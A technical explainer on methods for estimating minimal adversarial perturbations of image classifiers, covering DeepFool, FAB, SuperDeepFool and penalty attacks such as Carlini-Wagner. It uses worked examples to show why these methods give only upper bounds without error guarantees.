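# Approximate methods for finding minimal adversarial perturbations, and why they lack error bounds

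## Minimal distances, attacks and error bounds

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image as a list of numbers and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. A change to those numbers that is too small for a person to notice can change the label. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example and the change itself an adversarial perturbation. The smallest perturbation that changes the label of a given image is the minimal adversarial perturbation, and its size is a standard measure of how robust the classifier is at that image. Exact methods do not scale to the large networks in common use, so in practice researchers estimate this size with attacks, which are programs that search for a perturbation that changes the label and report its size. It has proved much harder to establish a limit on how far off these estimates can be than to assess how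 good they are.

### The problem

Take an input x, a list of n numbers between 0 and 1. For each class j the network computes a raw score fⱼ(x), called a logit, and its answer is the class with the highest one. If c is the correct class, the margin function is the score of c minus the highest score among the other classes:

m(x) = f_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of fⱼ(x).

The margin m is positive when the network classifies x correctly and zero where another class ties with the correct one. The inputs on which two classes tie for the highest score form the decision boundary. The gradient of m lists its rate of change with respect to each entry of x. It points in the direction in which m increases fastest per unit of Euclidean length, so a small step in the opposite direction decreases m fastest. A forward pass through the network computes the logits, and a backward pass computes a gradient. *AttackBench*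 (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts each pass as one query and measures an attack's computation in queries.

For an input that the network classifies correctly, the minimal distance is

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to: the class of x + δ differs from c, and x + δ stays in [0,1]ⁿ.

This is essentially the form that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use. The second condition, the "box", keeps the result a legal image. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, drop it to make the analysis easier, which is safe in one direction: removing a constraint can only lower a minimum, so the distance without the box is never larger than the distance with it. They also give a short argument for why the smallest perturbation ends exactly on the decision boundary. If it ended beyond, the straight line from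 x would have crossed the boundary earlier, and stopping there would have been cheaper. (This counts a tie as a success, a common convention.)

The subscript p specifies how to measure size. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, ℓ∞ is the largest change to any entry, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of entries that change. The same perturbation can have very different sizes under these measures. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. Changing every entry by 8/255, a common budget, gives a perturbation of size 0.031 in ℓ∞, about 1.74 in ℓ2 and about 96 in ℓ1.

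An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The untargeted minimal distance is the smallest of the targeted ones, so an attacker with enough computing time can search for it by trying every target in turn. This takes nine searches for ten classes and 999 for a thousand.

Attacks also differ in whether they fix the size of the perturbation. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds; the best-known examples are DeepFool (2016) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (2017). A fixed-budget attack searches for any successful perturbation of size at most ε. If it succeeds, d(x) is at most ε, but failure proves nothing, because the attack may have missed a perturbation that works. Running a fixed-budget attack repeatedly and bisecting on ε also gives a distance. A minimum-norm attack returns one directly, and in *Minimally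 distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) list as an advantage of their attack that a single run covers every ε.

### The linear case

For one kind of classifier the problem has a closed answer. Suppose there are two classes and the sign of f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 decides between them. At the origin f equals −10. To reach the boundary, a perturbation has to raise 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ to 10, and the cheapest way to do so depends on the norm. (Ignore the box for now.)

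| Norm for δ | Dual norm of the weights (3, 4) | Minimal distance | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 10/5 = 2 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (1.43, 1.43) |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: max(3, 4) = 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 | (0, 2.5) |

In ℓ∞ only the largest change counts, so once one entry has moved the other can move as far for free, and each unit of size buys 3 + 4 = 7 units of score. Under ℓ1 every unit of change costs the same wherever it falls. The best plan is to spend all of it on x₂, which has the larger weight, and a unit buys 4. In ℓ2 the best direction is that of the weights themselves, and a unit buys 5. This exchange rate, the most that a perturbation of size one can add to the score, is the dual norm of the weight vector. For a norm ℓp the dual is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ2 is its own dual while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. The general formula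 for a linear classifier with weights w is

d(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the minimal distance by growing a ball around x until it touches the boundary. The ℓ∞ ball is a square, which here touches the boundary at a corner, and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, which touches it at a tip.

The proof by Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, has two parts. First, Hölder's inequality states that |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, so no perturbation shorter than |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q can reach the boundary. Second, an explicit δ of exactly that length does reach it. Attacks on neural networks supply a perturbation that crosses the boundary, but no proof that all smaller ones fail.

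The box complicates even this example. If x₁ and x₂ must stay in [0,1], f is at most 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, so no adversarial example exists. If the box is widened to [0,2], the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ answers stay the same, but the ℓ1 answer (0, 2.5) falls outside it. The nearest replacement is (0.67, 2), at an ℓ1 distance of 2.67. There is no longer a one-line formula, though the problem remains easy. Croce and Hein describe a procedure for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ that either finds the nearest adversarial point in the box or detects that there is none, in about the time it takes to sort the n entries.

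### Why a deep network has no such formula

The linear problem is easy because it is convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the inputs on the far side of a straight boundary form such a set. The p-norm is also a convex function when p is at least 1. In a convex problem, any locally optimal point is also globally optimal, which Rosenberg's *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe’s Convex Optimization* lists as a fundamental fact. A search that can find no improvement nearby has therefore found a minimal perturbation and can stop.

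This does not hold for the inputs that a deep network misclassifies. They can lie on several sides of x, in separate regions with curved or jagged edges. The difficulty comes entirely from the constraint, since the objective ‖δ‖ is as well behaved as before.

An attack can overestimate the minimal distance even with only three classes and a single input number x. Suppose the correct class leads the second class by 4 − x and the third by 10 + 10x. At x = 0 the leads are 4 and 10, so the second class is the closest rival and the margin function there is 4 − x. An attack that descends this function moves right, finds a tie at x = 4 and returns an attack distance of 4. But the lead over the third class shrinks ten times as fast in the other direction and reaches zero at x = −1, so the minimal distance is 1 and the attack overestimates it by 300%.

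Because this classifier is still linear, the error can be fixed by applying the formula to each rival separately, which gives 4/1 and 10/10, and keeping the smaller value. This fix does not work for deep networks. Many are built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, so the network is piecewise linear. The formula is exact inside the piece that contains x. If that piece ends before the decision boundary, the formula describes a boundary that does not exist, and the real one may lie in a piece about which the gradient at x carries no information. Finding the minimal distance exactly requires accounting for all the pieces that could matter, and the problem is NP-hard in general.

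### Error bounds, certified lower bounds and brackets

Write a(x) for the attack distance, the size of the perturbation that an attack returns. An error bound is a proved limit on how far a(x) can exceed d(x). It can be additive,

a(x) ≤ d(x) + k,

or multiplicative,

a(x) ≤ r · d(x), with r at least 1.

A multiplicative bound with r = 1.2 limits the over-estimate to 20% of the minimal distance. An additive bound of k = 0.1 is useful when the minimal distance is 2, because it limits the over-estimate to 5%. When the minimal distance is 0.05, the same bound allows an over-estimate of 200%, so it provides almost no information.

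Some error bounds are known before the algorithm runs. A theorem may guarantee that on every input of a stated class, the algorithm returns at most r times the optimum. Computer scientists reserve the name "approximation algorithm" for methods with such a guarantee and call the rest heuristics. For example, a very simple algorithm for the problem of covering all the edges of a network with as few nodes as possible never uses more than twice the minimum. Other error bounds become available only after the run and apply to a single input, so r may be 1.1 for one image and 6 for the next. An average error is not a bound for any particular image, because a mean over-estimate of 10% is compatible with nine exact answers and a tenth that is twice the true minimum.

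A successful perturbation of size a(x) shows only that the minimal distance is at most a(x), so an attack's success alone does not bound its error. In the three-class example, the attack would have returned 4 even if the third class had not existed and 4 had been the correct answer. Running more attacks and keeping the smallest result may well improve the estimate, but it still gives only an upper bound.

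Attacks don't provide a lower bound on d(x), and any error bound requires one, because a(x) ≤ r · d(x) is equivalent to d(x) ≥ a(x)/r. Proving an error bound therefore proves that no perturbation smaller than a(x)/r succeeds, which makes a(x)/r a certified lower bound. *CNN-Cert* (2018) defines a certified lower bound as a size up to which every perturbation leaves the predicted class unchanged. *PROVEN* (2018) explains that "certified" here means the bound holds with certainty, not just with some probability.

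Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) observe in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that any attack method supplies an upper bound on the minimal distance, while a lower bound is not easy to find. They start from a theorem that generalises the linear formula. It divides the correct class's lead over each rival class by the fastest rate at which that lead can change anywhere in the region (its Lipschitz constant), and the smallest quotient is a lower bound on the minimal distance. In the example at the origin, the rate is 5 everywhere and the theorem gives 10/5 = 2, the exact answer. In a deep network the rate varies from point to point and nobody can check every point, so Weng and colleagues sample gradients and use a statistical model to extrapolate to the largest. If this estimate of the fastest rate is too low, the quotient is too high, and the supposed lower bound may exceed the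 minimal distance. *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that this often happens. The resulting score may still be a useful estimate, but it does not guarantee that no smaller adversarial perturbation exists.

The minimal distance lies between a certified lower bound and the distance found by an attack, so dividing the attack distance by the lower bound gives a multiplicative error bound for that input. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports both for ten images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The attack distances came from projected gradient descent, a fixed-budget attack, with bisection on the budget. The lower bounds came from replacing the network's constraints with looser convex ones that a solver can handle. For networks with ordinary training, or with training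 on adversarial examples, the attack distances were 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds, so the attack had over-estimated the minimal distance by at most 50% in the best case and at most 400% in the worst. The true over-estimates may have been far smaller, because a loose lower bound also widens the gap.

Brau and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, no earlier work on fast attacks had bounded the error at all.

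### What an over-estimate does to a robustness score

Researchers usually report robust accuracy rather than distances for individual images. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under every perturbation up to size ε. The robustness curve plots this share against ε, starting at ordinary accuracy for ε = 0 and falling as ε grows. Its height at ε is the share of images whose minimal distance exceeds ε. Since minimal distances are unknown, published curves use attack distances, which can't be smaller, and so lie on or above the true curve.

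Suppose four images have minimal distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and an attack returns values 50% too large (0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2). At ε = 0.5 the true robust accuracy is 50%, but the measured accuracy is 75%, so the weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Scionis and colleagues criticise current benchmarks for the same reason, since a high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, with no way to tell which.

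The robustness ranking of two models can depend on the perturbation budget, even before attack error is considered. Risse and colleagues measured the robust error (one minus robust accuracy) of five CIFAR-10 classifiers at several ℓ∞ budgets. At ε = 1/255, a network with adversarial training had an error of 0.38, against 0.43 for one trained with a robust loss. At 4/255 the order had reversed, with 0.68 against 0.57, and by 8/255 the gap had grown to 0.92 against 0.73. Risse and colleagues therefore recommend comparing whole curves of robust error against budget. But these curves are also computed from attack distances, and the lead at 1/255 is only five percentage points. If the attack over-estimated distances more on one network than on the other, that alone could account for the lead.

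## DeepFool and other attacks that linearise the decision boundary

A single formula gives the minimal distance to a linear classifier's decision boundary, and a smooth network behaves almost like a linear classifier close to any given point. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) therefore replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats this from the new point until the class changes. Two later attacks, FAB and SuperDeepFool, keep the linear approximation and try to correct the errors that arise when the real boundary is curved.

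### How DeepFool works

Take two classes first, with the sign of f(x) deciding between them. Near the current point xᵢ, a small change r moves the score to roughly f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r, where ∇f is the gradient. The smallest r that brings this approximation to zero is

rᵢ = − f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²,

and the next point is xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ. The jump has length |f(xᵢ)| / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂, which is the linear formula for ℓ2 with the gradient in place of the weights. If the sign of f has not changed at the new point, DeepFool computes a new gradient there and jumps again. Its output is the sum of all the jumps. In practice the points often close in on the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the sum by 1.02 to push it over. On a linear classifier the first jump lands on the boundary, and apart from this 2% the answer is exact.

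With a single input number, the update becomes x − f(x)/f′(x), which is Newton's method for finding a root of f. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the two-class version of DeepFool is Newton's method for one equation in many unknowns. This helps explain DeepFool's weaknesses, because Newton's method is designed to find a root and has no mechanism for favouring the one nearest to the starting point.

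With more than two classes, DeepFool has to decide which boundary to jump to. Let c be the original class. For every other class k it computes the gap in scores, gₖ = fₖ(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ), and the gradient of that gap, wₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f_c(xᵢ). The linearised boundary with class k then lies at distance |gₖ| / ‖wₖ‖₂. DeepFool picks the class l with the smallest distance and jumps by

rᵢ = |g_l| w_l / ‖w_l‖₂².

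This rule gave the right answer in the earlier three-class example. DeepFool repeats the comparison at every step, so it may start by moving towards one class and finish in another.

DeepFool needs two changes to work with other norms. It compares the classes using the dual norm of wₖ instead of ‖wₖ‖₂, and its step to the linearised boundary becomes the smallest perturbation in the chosen norm. For ℓ∞, this step moves every entry with a non-zero weight by the same amount, |g_l| / ‖w_l‖₁, up or down according to the sign of its weight. For ℓ1, the smallest step changes only one entry, which soon reaches the limits on pixel values. *SparseFool* (2018) therefore includes those limits when it solves the ℓ1 problem on a linearised boundary.

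### Cost and the original results

One forward pass gives all the logits at a point, but each rival class requires its own gradient. Brau and colleagues put the total at 2CK forward and backward passes for C classes and K steps, with K about 3. That makes 60 passes for ten classes and 6,000 for a thousand.

In the original experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool and two older attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of fixed size along the signs of the gradient. The method of Szegedy and colleagues (2014) minimises a series of penalised objectives. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation divided by the ℓ2 size of the image, with the time per image in brackets.

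| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
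| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

DeepFool needed fewer than three iterations and ran more than 30 times as fast as the method of Szegedy and colleagues, with perturbations 4% to 23% smaller. Only the ratios between running times are still informative, because the ImageNet times come from a small graphics card and the others from a 2015 laptop. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the smallest step size that fooled the network on 90% of a dataset's images and used it for the whole dataset, so images that were easy to fool got larger perturbations than they needed.

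The DeepFool paper shows how a crude attack can give a misleading measure of robustness. In one experiment, the Network in Network classifier was trained further on fast-gradient-sign examples, and its robustness was tracked with both attacks. DeepFool detected a loss of robustness after the first extra pass through the data. The fast gradient sign method missed that loss and exaggerated the later effect of the training.

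The DeepFool paper acknowledges that the algorithm is greedy and "not guaranteed to converge to the optimal perturbation". Its authors only believed that the perturbations were close to minimal. Their evidence was that two other attacks did worse, which does not bound DeepFool's own error.

### A curved boundary

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show how large the error can get. Let

f(x, y) = 1 − x − 8y²,

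with one class where f is positive and the other where it is negative. The boundary is a parabola lying on its side, with its tip at (1, 0) and its arms sweeping back past the origin. Take the origin as the input. There f equals 1 and the gradient is (−1, 0), because the y² term is flat at y = 0. The linear approximation is 1 − x, and DeepFool jumps to (1, 0). This point lies exactly on the real boundary, so DeepFool stops and returns a distance of 1, or 1.02 with the final push.

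The minimal distance is about a third of that. Boundary points satisfy x = 1 − 8y², so their squared distance from the origin is

(1 − 8y²)² + y² = 1 − 15y² + 64y⁴.

The distance is smallest at y² = 15/128, where x = 1/16 and the distance is √31/16 ≈ 0.348. DeepFool's estimate of 1 is therefore 187% too large. Pixel limits don't cause this error, since both DeepFool's point (1, 0) and the nearest point, about (0.06, 0.34), lie in the box [0,1]².

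A sharper bend makes matters worse. With a coefficient c in place of 8, and c above 1/2, DeepFool still returns 1 while the minimal distance is √(4c − 1)/(2c). The ratio between them is

2c / √(4c − 1),

which is 2.87 for c = 8, about 10 for c = 100 and about 100 for c = 10,000. Even for parabolas, then, no fixed factor limits the over-estimate.

Checking whether the perturbation is parallel to the gradient at its endpoint, an obvious test because the shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, would not reveal the mistake. At (1, 0) the perturbation is (1, 0) and the gradient is (−1, 0), so the perturbation passes. The point is stationary, meaning that the distance does not change to first order along the boundary. But because of the −15y² term, the distance falls in both directions along the boundary, so (1, 0) is the farthest boundary point in its neighbourhood.

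This also happens off the axis of symmetry. From (0, 0.001), DeepFool jumps to a point just beyond the boundary and still returns a perturbation of size 1.00, although the minimal distance is 0.347. From (0, 0.1), it fails differently. The gradient now tilts towards the nearer arm, and the first jump ends at (0.26, 0.51), well past the boundary. DeepFool stops there because the class has changed, at a distance of 0.49, when 0.25 would have been enough. Shrinking the perturbation along its own line until it only just changes the class removes the overshoot and reduces the distance to 0.27. The remaining excess comes from the perturbation's direction, so a search along the same line cannot remove it.

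### FAB: pulling each step back towards the input

After its first step, DeepFool no longer uses the starting point. Each step is the shortest route from the current point to the linearised boundary, but nothing keeps the sum of the steps short. Croce and Hein designed the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack to correct this.

FAB begins each iteration as DeepFool does, by linearising the boundaries at the current point xᵢ and choosing the nearest. It then projects two points onto that flat boundary, the current point xᵢ and the original input x. Both projections respect the pixel limits exactly, whereas DeepFool ignores the limits and clips the result afterwards. If the flat boundary does not pass through the box at all, FAB goes to the corner of the box closest to it. The new point is a weighted average of the two projections, with weight α on the projection of the original input:

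α = min { a / (a + b), α_max }.

Here a is the distance from xᵢ to the flat boundary and b is the distance from x to it. Both projections lie on the flat boundary, so any average of them does too, and a larger α does no harm as long as the linear approximation holds. But the approximation is made at xᵢ and may be poor near the projection of x, so Croce and Hein cap α at 0.1 (0.05 for ImageNet-type photographs). They also lengthen the steps slightly, by 5% on the smaller datasets, to cross the boundary sooner.

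When FAB finds an adversarial point, it records the point, moves 10% of the way back towards the original input and continues from there. It runs for 100 iterations in most of the experiments. It then searches the line between the input and the closest adversarial point found for the decision boundary, which takes three forward passes. The procedure can restart from a random point whose distance from the input is half the smallest distance found so far.

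On the parabola, FAB needs random restarts to improve on DeepFool. Its first run starts at the origin, where both projections are (1, 0), and every later point stays on the axis. So without restarts, FAB returns a distance of 1, the same as DeepFool. With Croce and Hein's settings, a restart from (0.3, 0.4) reaches adversarial points at distances of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.38 in its first three steps, close to the minimum of 0.348.

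Croce and Hein report average distances for six networks, three for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. The norm in brackets is the one used in adversarial training.

| Network | ℓ2, DeepFool | ℓ2, FAB | ℓ∞, DeepFool | ℓ∞, FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.078 | 0.066 |
| MNIST, adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 4.95 | 1.12 | 0.508 | 0.326 |
| MNIST, adversarial training (ℓ2) | 3.10 | 2.24 | 0.249 | 0.170 |
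| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (ℓ2) | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.026 | 0.019 |

When one attack finds smaller perturbations than another, the difference gives a lower bound on the other attack's error. Compared with FAB, DeepFool's average ℓ2 distance was too large by at least 13% on the ordinary MNIST network, roughly 30% on the CIFAR-10 networks, and 340% on the MNIST network with ℓ∞ adversarial training. Each average covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, so the comparison is slightly rough. FAB's distances are also upper bounds on the minimal distances, so DeepFool's real errors may be larger.

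Results on the network with the 340% error also show how much FAB depends on restarts. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, the network's measured robust accuracy was 91.6% under DeepFool and 64.4% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under FAB it was 15.6% with one start, 1.8% with ten and 0.2% with a hundred. An evaluation that stopped after one start would have wrongly counted about one image in six as robust.

Other attacks were stronger than FAB in some tests. On the same network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.325, FAB with 100 starts reduced robust accuracy to 81.3%, while a fixed-budget attack reduced it to 64.2%. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, projected gradient descent did slightly better than FAB on average in both ℓ2 (31.75% robust accuracy against 33.24%) and ℓ∞ (26.91% against 27.83%).

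Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, so 100 iterations take about 300 passes per start. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ten starts took 1,209 seconds, compared with 3,691 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. However, the backward pass must compute gradients for every class, which takes a lot of time and memory when there are a thousand classes. For such problems, Croce and Hein offer a version that fixes one rival class per start, beginning with the second most likely, and needs only the gradient of a single score difference. This version still counts any wrong class as a success.

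The only proposition in the FAB paper is that FAB's output stays the same if all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant or the same constant is added to each. DeepFool's steps also have this property, since the constant cancels between f and its gradient, but some attacks lack it. Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 defence at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Projected gradient descent on the usual training loss left 90.2% robust accuracy. After they divided the logits by a million, which changes no decision, the same attack left 12.9%, or 2.5% with a better step size. FAB left 0.3% on the original network without any adjustment. The proposition rules out this kind of failure for FAB, but it does not cover convergence or how much larger than the minimum its perturbations may be.

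### SuperDeepFool: restoring the right angle

A minimal perturbation ends on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tested whether DeepFool's perturbations do both.

A minimal perturbation ends on the decision boundary, so it stops working if it is scaled by any factor γ just below 1. When DeepFool's perturbations on a CIFAR-10 network were scaled this way, their success rate dropped sharply only near γ = 0.9, so a typical perturbation was about 10% longer than its direction required. A minimal perturbation is also parallel to the gradient at its end point, which means the cosine between them is 1. DeepFool's average cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but 0.14 on a ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a Wide ResNet, both larger. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, so on the larger networks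 the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

Their remedy is a projection step. Write r for the total perturbation so far and ∇f for the gradient at x + r. The step keeps only the part of r that lies along this gradient:

r ← (r·∇f) ∇f / ‖∇f‖₂².

The projection makes r perpendicular to the boundary, as estimated at the current point, and multiplies its length by the cosine of the angle between r and the gradient. It usually also moves the point off the boundary, so more DeepFool jumps may be needed. SDF(m, n) alternates m jumps with n projections. The best variant, SDF(∞, 1), jumps until the class changes, projects once, and repeats both steps if the projection restores the original class. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it reduced the median distance from 0.15 to 0.10 but increased the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. With three projections after each jump, the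 median fell only to 0.14, perhaps because repeated projection undoes the progress towards the boundary.

The parabola example shows which errors the projection can correct. In the table below, DeepFool is run without its 2% overshoot, and the line search shrinks a perturbation until it only just succeeds.

| Input | DeepFool | DeepFool, line search | SDF(∞, 1), line search | Minimal distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
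| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.348 |
| (0, 0.001) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.347 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

From (0, 0.1), a single projection corrects the direction almost perfectly. From the origin, it does nothing, because the perturbation (1, 0) already lies along the gradient. SuperDeepFool is designed to find a point where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, but the boundary point that is locally farthest from the input also meets this condition.

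Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added the same kind of line search to DeepFool and SuperDeepFool on four CIFAR-10 networks. It shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19%, for example from 1.73 to 1.40, but SuperDeepFool's by at most 10%. Even with the line search, DeepFool's perturbations were still 9% to 78% longer than SuperDeepFool's. Overshoot therefore explains only part of DeepFool's error on these networks, and on two of them the wrong direction accounts for more of the error than overshoot does.

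Their main comparison reports the median ℓ2 distance, with the average number of gradients per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | FAB | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.26 (14) | 0.11 (100) | 0.09 (25) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.31 (23) | 0.10 (900) | 0.09 (37) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, adversarial training | 1.36 (34) | 0.81 (900) | 0.80 (49) |
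| MNIST network trained for provable robustness | 5.31 (43) | 3.34 (10,000) | 1.37 (52) |

SuperDeepFool has the smallest distance in every row, and its gradient count stays close to DeepFool's. On the ImageNet networks its distances are only slightly smaller than FAB's, and its main advantage is speed. Computing one gradient per rival class would take 999 gradients for a single DeepFool step on ImageNet, so a count of 23 implies that the implementation tried only a few rivals or counted many gradients as one. FAB's poor result on the MNIST network is consistent with what Croce and Hein found about restarts. A single start of 1,000 iterations on ten classes would use 10,000 gradients, so this run probably had no restarts. On the same network, ALMA, an attack from the penalty family, found a smaller distance than SuperDeepFool, 1.26, with 1,000 gradients, which means that SuperDeepFool's median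 was at least 9% too high.

SuperDeepFool raised the average cosine to 0.72 on the ResNet-18 and 0.80 on the Wide ResNet, but these correspond to angles of 44 and 37 degrees, which also leave room for improvement.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove a convergence result for each of the two operations. The one for DeepFool's jumps has these assumptions:

- There are two classes, and f is continuously differentiable.
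- The gradient of f is β-Lipschitz, so it changes by at most β per unit of distance.
- A ball of radius ε around the input contains a point of the boundary.
- The gradient has length at least ζ everywhere in that ball.
- ε < (ζ/β)².

The conclusion is that the jumps converge to a point on the boundary. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, because their gradients change abruptly from one linear piece to the next. The last assumption also looks like a mistake. The proof ends by using a different one, βε/ζ² < 1, and whether either holds depends on the units of measurement. Rescaling pixel values from 0 to 1 to 0 to 255 can change whether a condition holds, but it has no effect on what DeepFool does. The usual condition for Newton's method, a first jump that is short compared with ζ/β, does not depend on the units and is presumably close to the intended assumption.

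For the projection step, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues assume only that f is differentiable and conclude that repeated projections either converge to a perturbation parallel to the gradient at its end point or shrink to zero. Their proof shows slightly less, that the angle between the perturbation and the gradient goes to zero if the perturbation does not. Neither theorem covers alternating the two operations, and the researchers acknowledge that even a local guarantee for the full attack is still missing. Such a guarantee would not bound the error either, because the point (1, 0) on the parabola satisfies both conditions and is nearly three times too far away.

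DeepFool is still used where speed matters more than making the perturbation a few per cent smaller. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) runs it on images already identified as adversarial, attacking them a second time to correct their labels. Researchers now largely use other attacks to measure robustness. FAB is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the ensemble behind a standard ranking of robust models, but the pool of seven minimum-norm attacks that Scionis and colleagues assembled in 2026 does not include DeepFool, FAB or SuperDeepFool. One of the seven still uses linearisation to set its initial search radius, which it calculates from the score and the dual norm of the gradient and then adjusts as it runs.

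## The Carlini-Wagner attack and other penalty methods

DeepFool and the attacks derived from it treat reaching the decision boundary and shortening the perturbation as separate operations. Penalty methods combine the two aims in one function and minimise it:

‖δ‖ + c · loss(x + δ).

The loss is positive while the network still gives the correct answer and, in the best-known version, zero once the class has changed. The weight c sets the trade-off between keeping δ small and moving towards another class. If c is too small, the function is lowest near the original image and the attack fails. The attack therefore has to search for c as well as δ, which multiplies the computation it needs.

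### The search over c in one dimension

Take a single input number and suppose that the class changes when the perturbation δ reaches 2, so the minimal distance is 2. With the size squared, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack, the problem is to minimise

δ² + c · max(2 − δ, 0).

For δ below 2, the slope is 2δ − c, which is zero at δ = c/2. If c is less than 4, this point is short of the boundary and the attack fails. If c is 4 or more, the function falls until δ = 2 and rises afterwards, so the minimiser is exactly 2. Bisection on c from 0 to 10 goes as follows.

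| c | Minimiser | Class changed? | Remaining range for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | yes | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | no | 2.5 to 5 |
| 3.75 | 1.875 | no | 3.75 to 5 |
| 4.375 | 2 | yes | 3.75 to 4.375 |
| 4.0625 | 2 | yes | 3.75 to 4.0625 |

The search converges to c = 4, but the first value of c had already given the exact distance, because the loss stops decreasing at zero and has a kink there. With the plain loss 2 − δ, the minimiser would be c/2, so only c = 4 would give the right answer, and c = 5 would overshoot to 2.5. With the squared loss max(2 − δ, 0)², the minimiser is 2c/(1 + c), which stays below 2 however large c becomes.

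### The L-BFGS attack

The first attack on neural networks of this kind came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong class l and minimised

c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l)

within the pixel limits. The loss is the one used in training, typically cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to class l. The optimiser was L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates curvature from recent gradients. Here c multiplies the size instead of the loss, so a large c keeps the perturbation small. The paper describes a line search for the smallest c that still produces class l, but with the weight in this position, the smallest perturbation should come from the largest such c.

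Szegedy and colleagues note that the method would be exact for a convex loss but is only approximate for neural networks. It still found perturbations that made an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassify every training image. These perturbations averaged 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, or about 1.6 in ℓ2 norm). Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the fast gradient sign method, describes L-BFGS as reliable at finding adversarial examples. But L-BFGS required too much computation at the time to run inside a training loop.

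### The parts of the Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the penalty framework and tested its components separately. Their paper appeared at a conference in 2017, which is the date usually attached to the attack. The ℓ2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(highest other logit − z_t, −κ),

where z_t is the logit of the target class t at x + δ. With the confidence setting κ at zero, the second term vanishes as soon as the target class wins.

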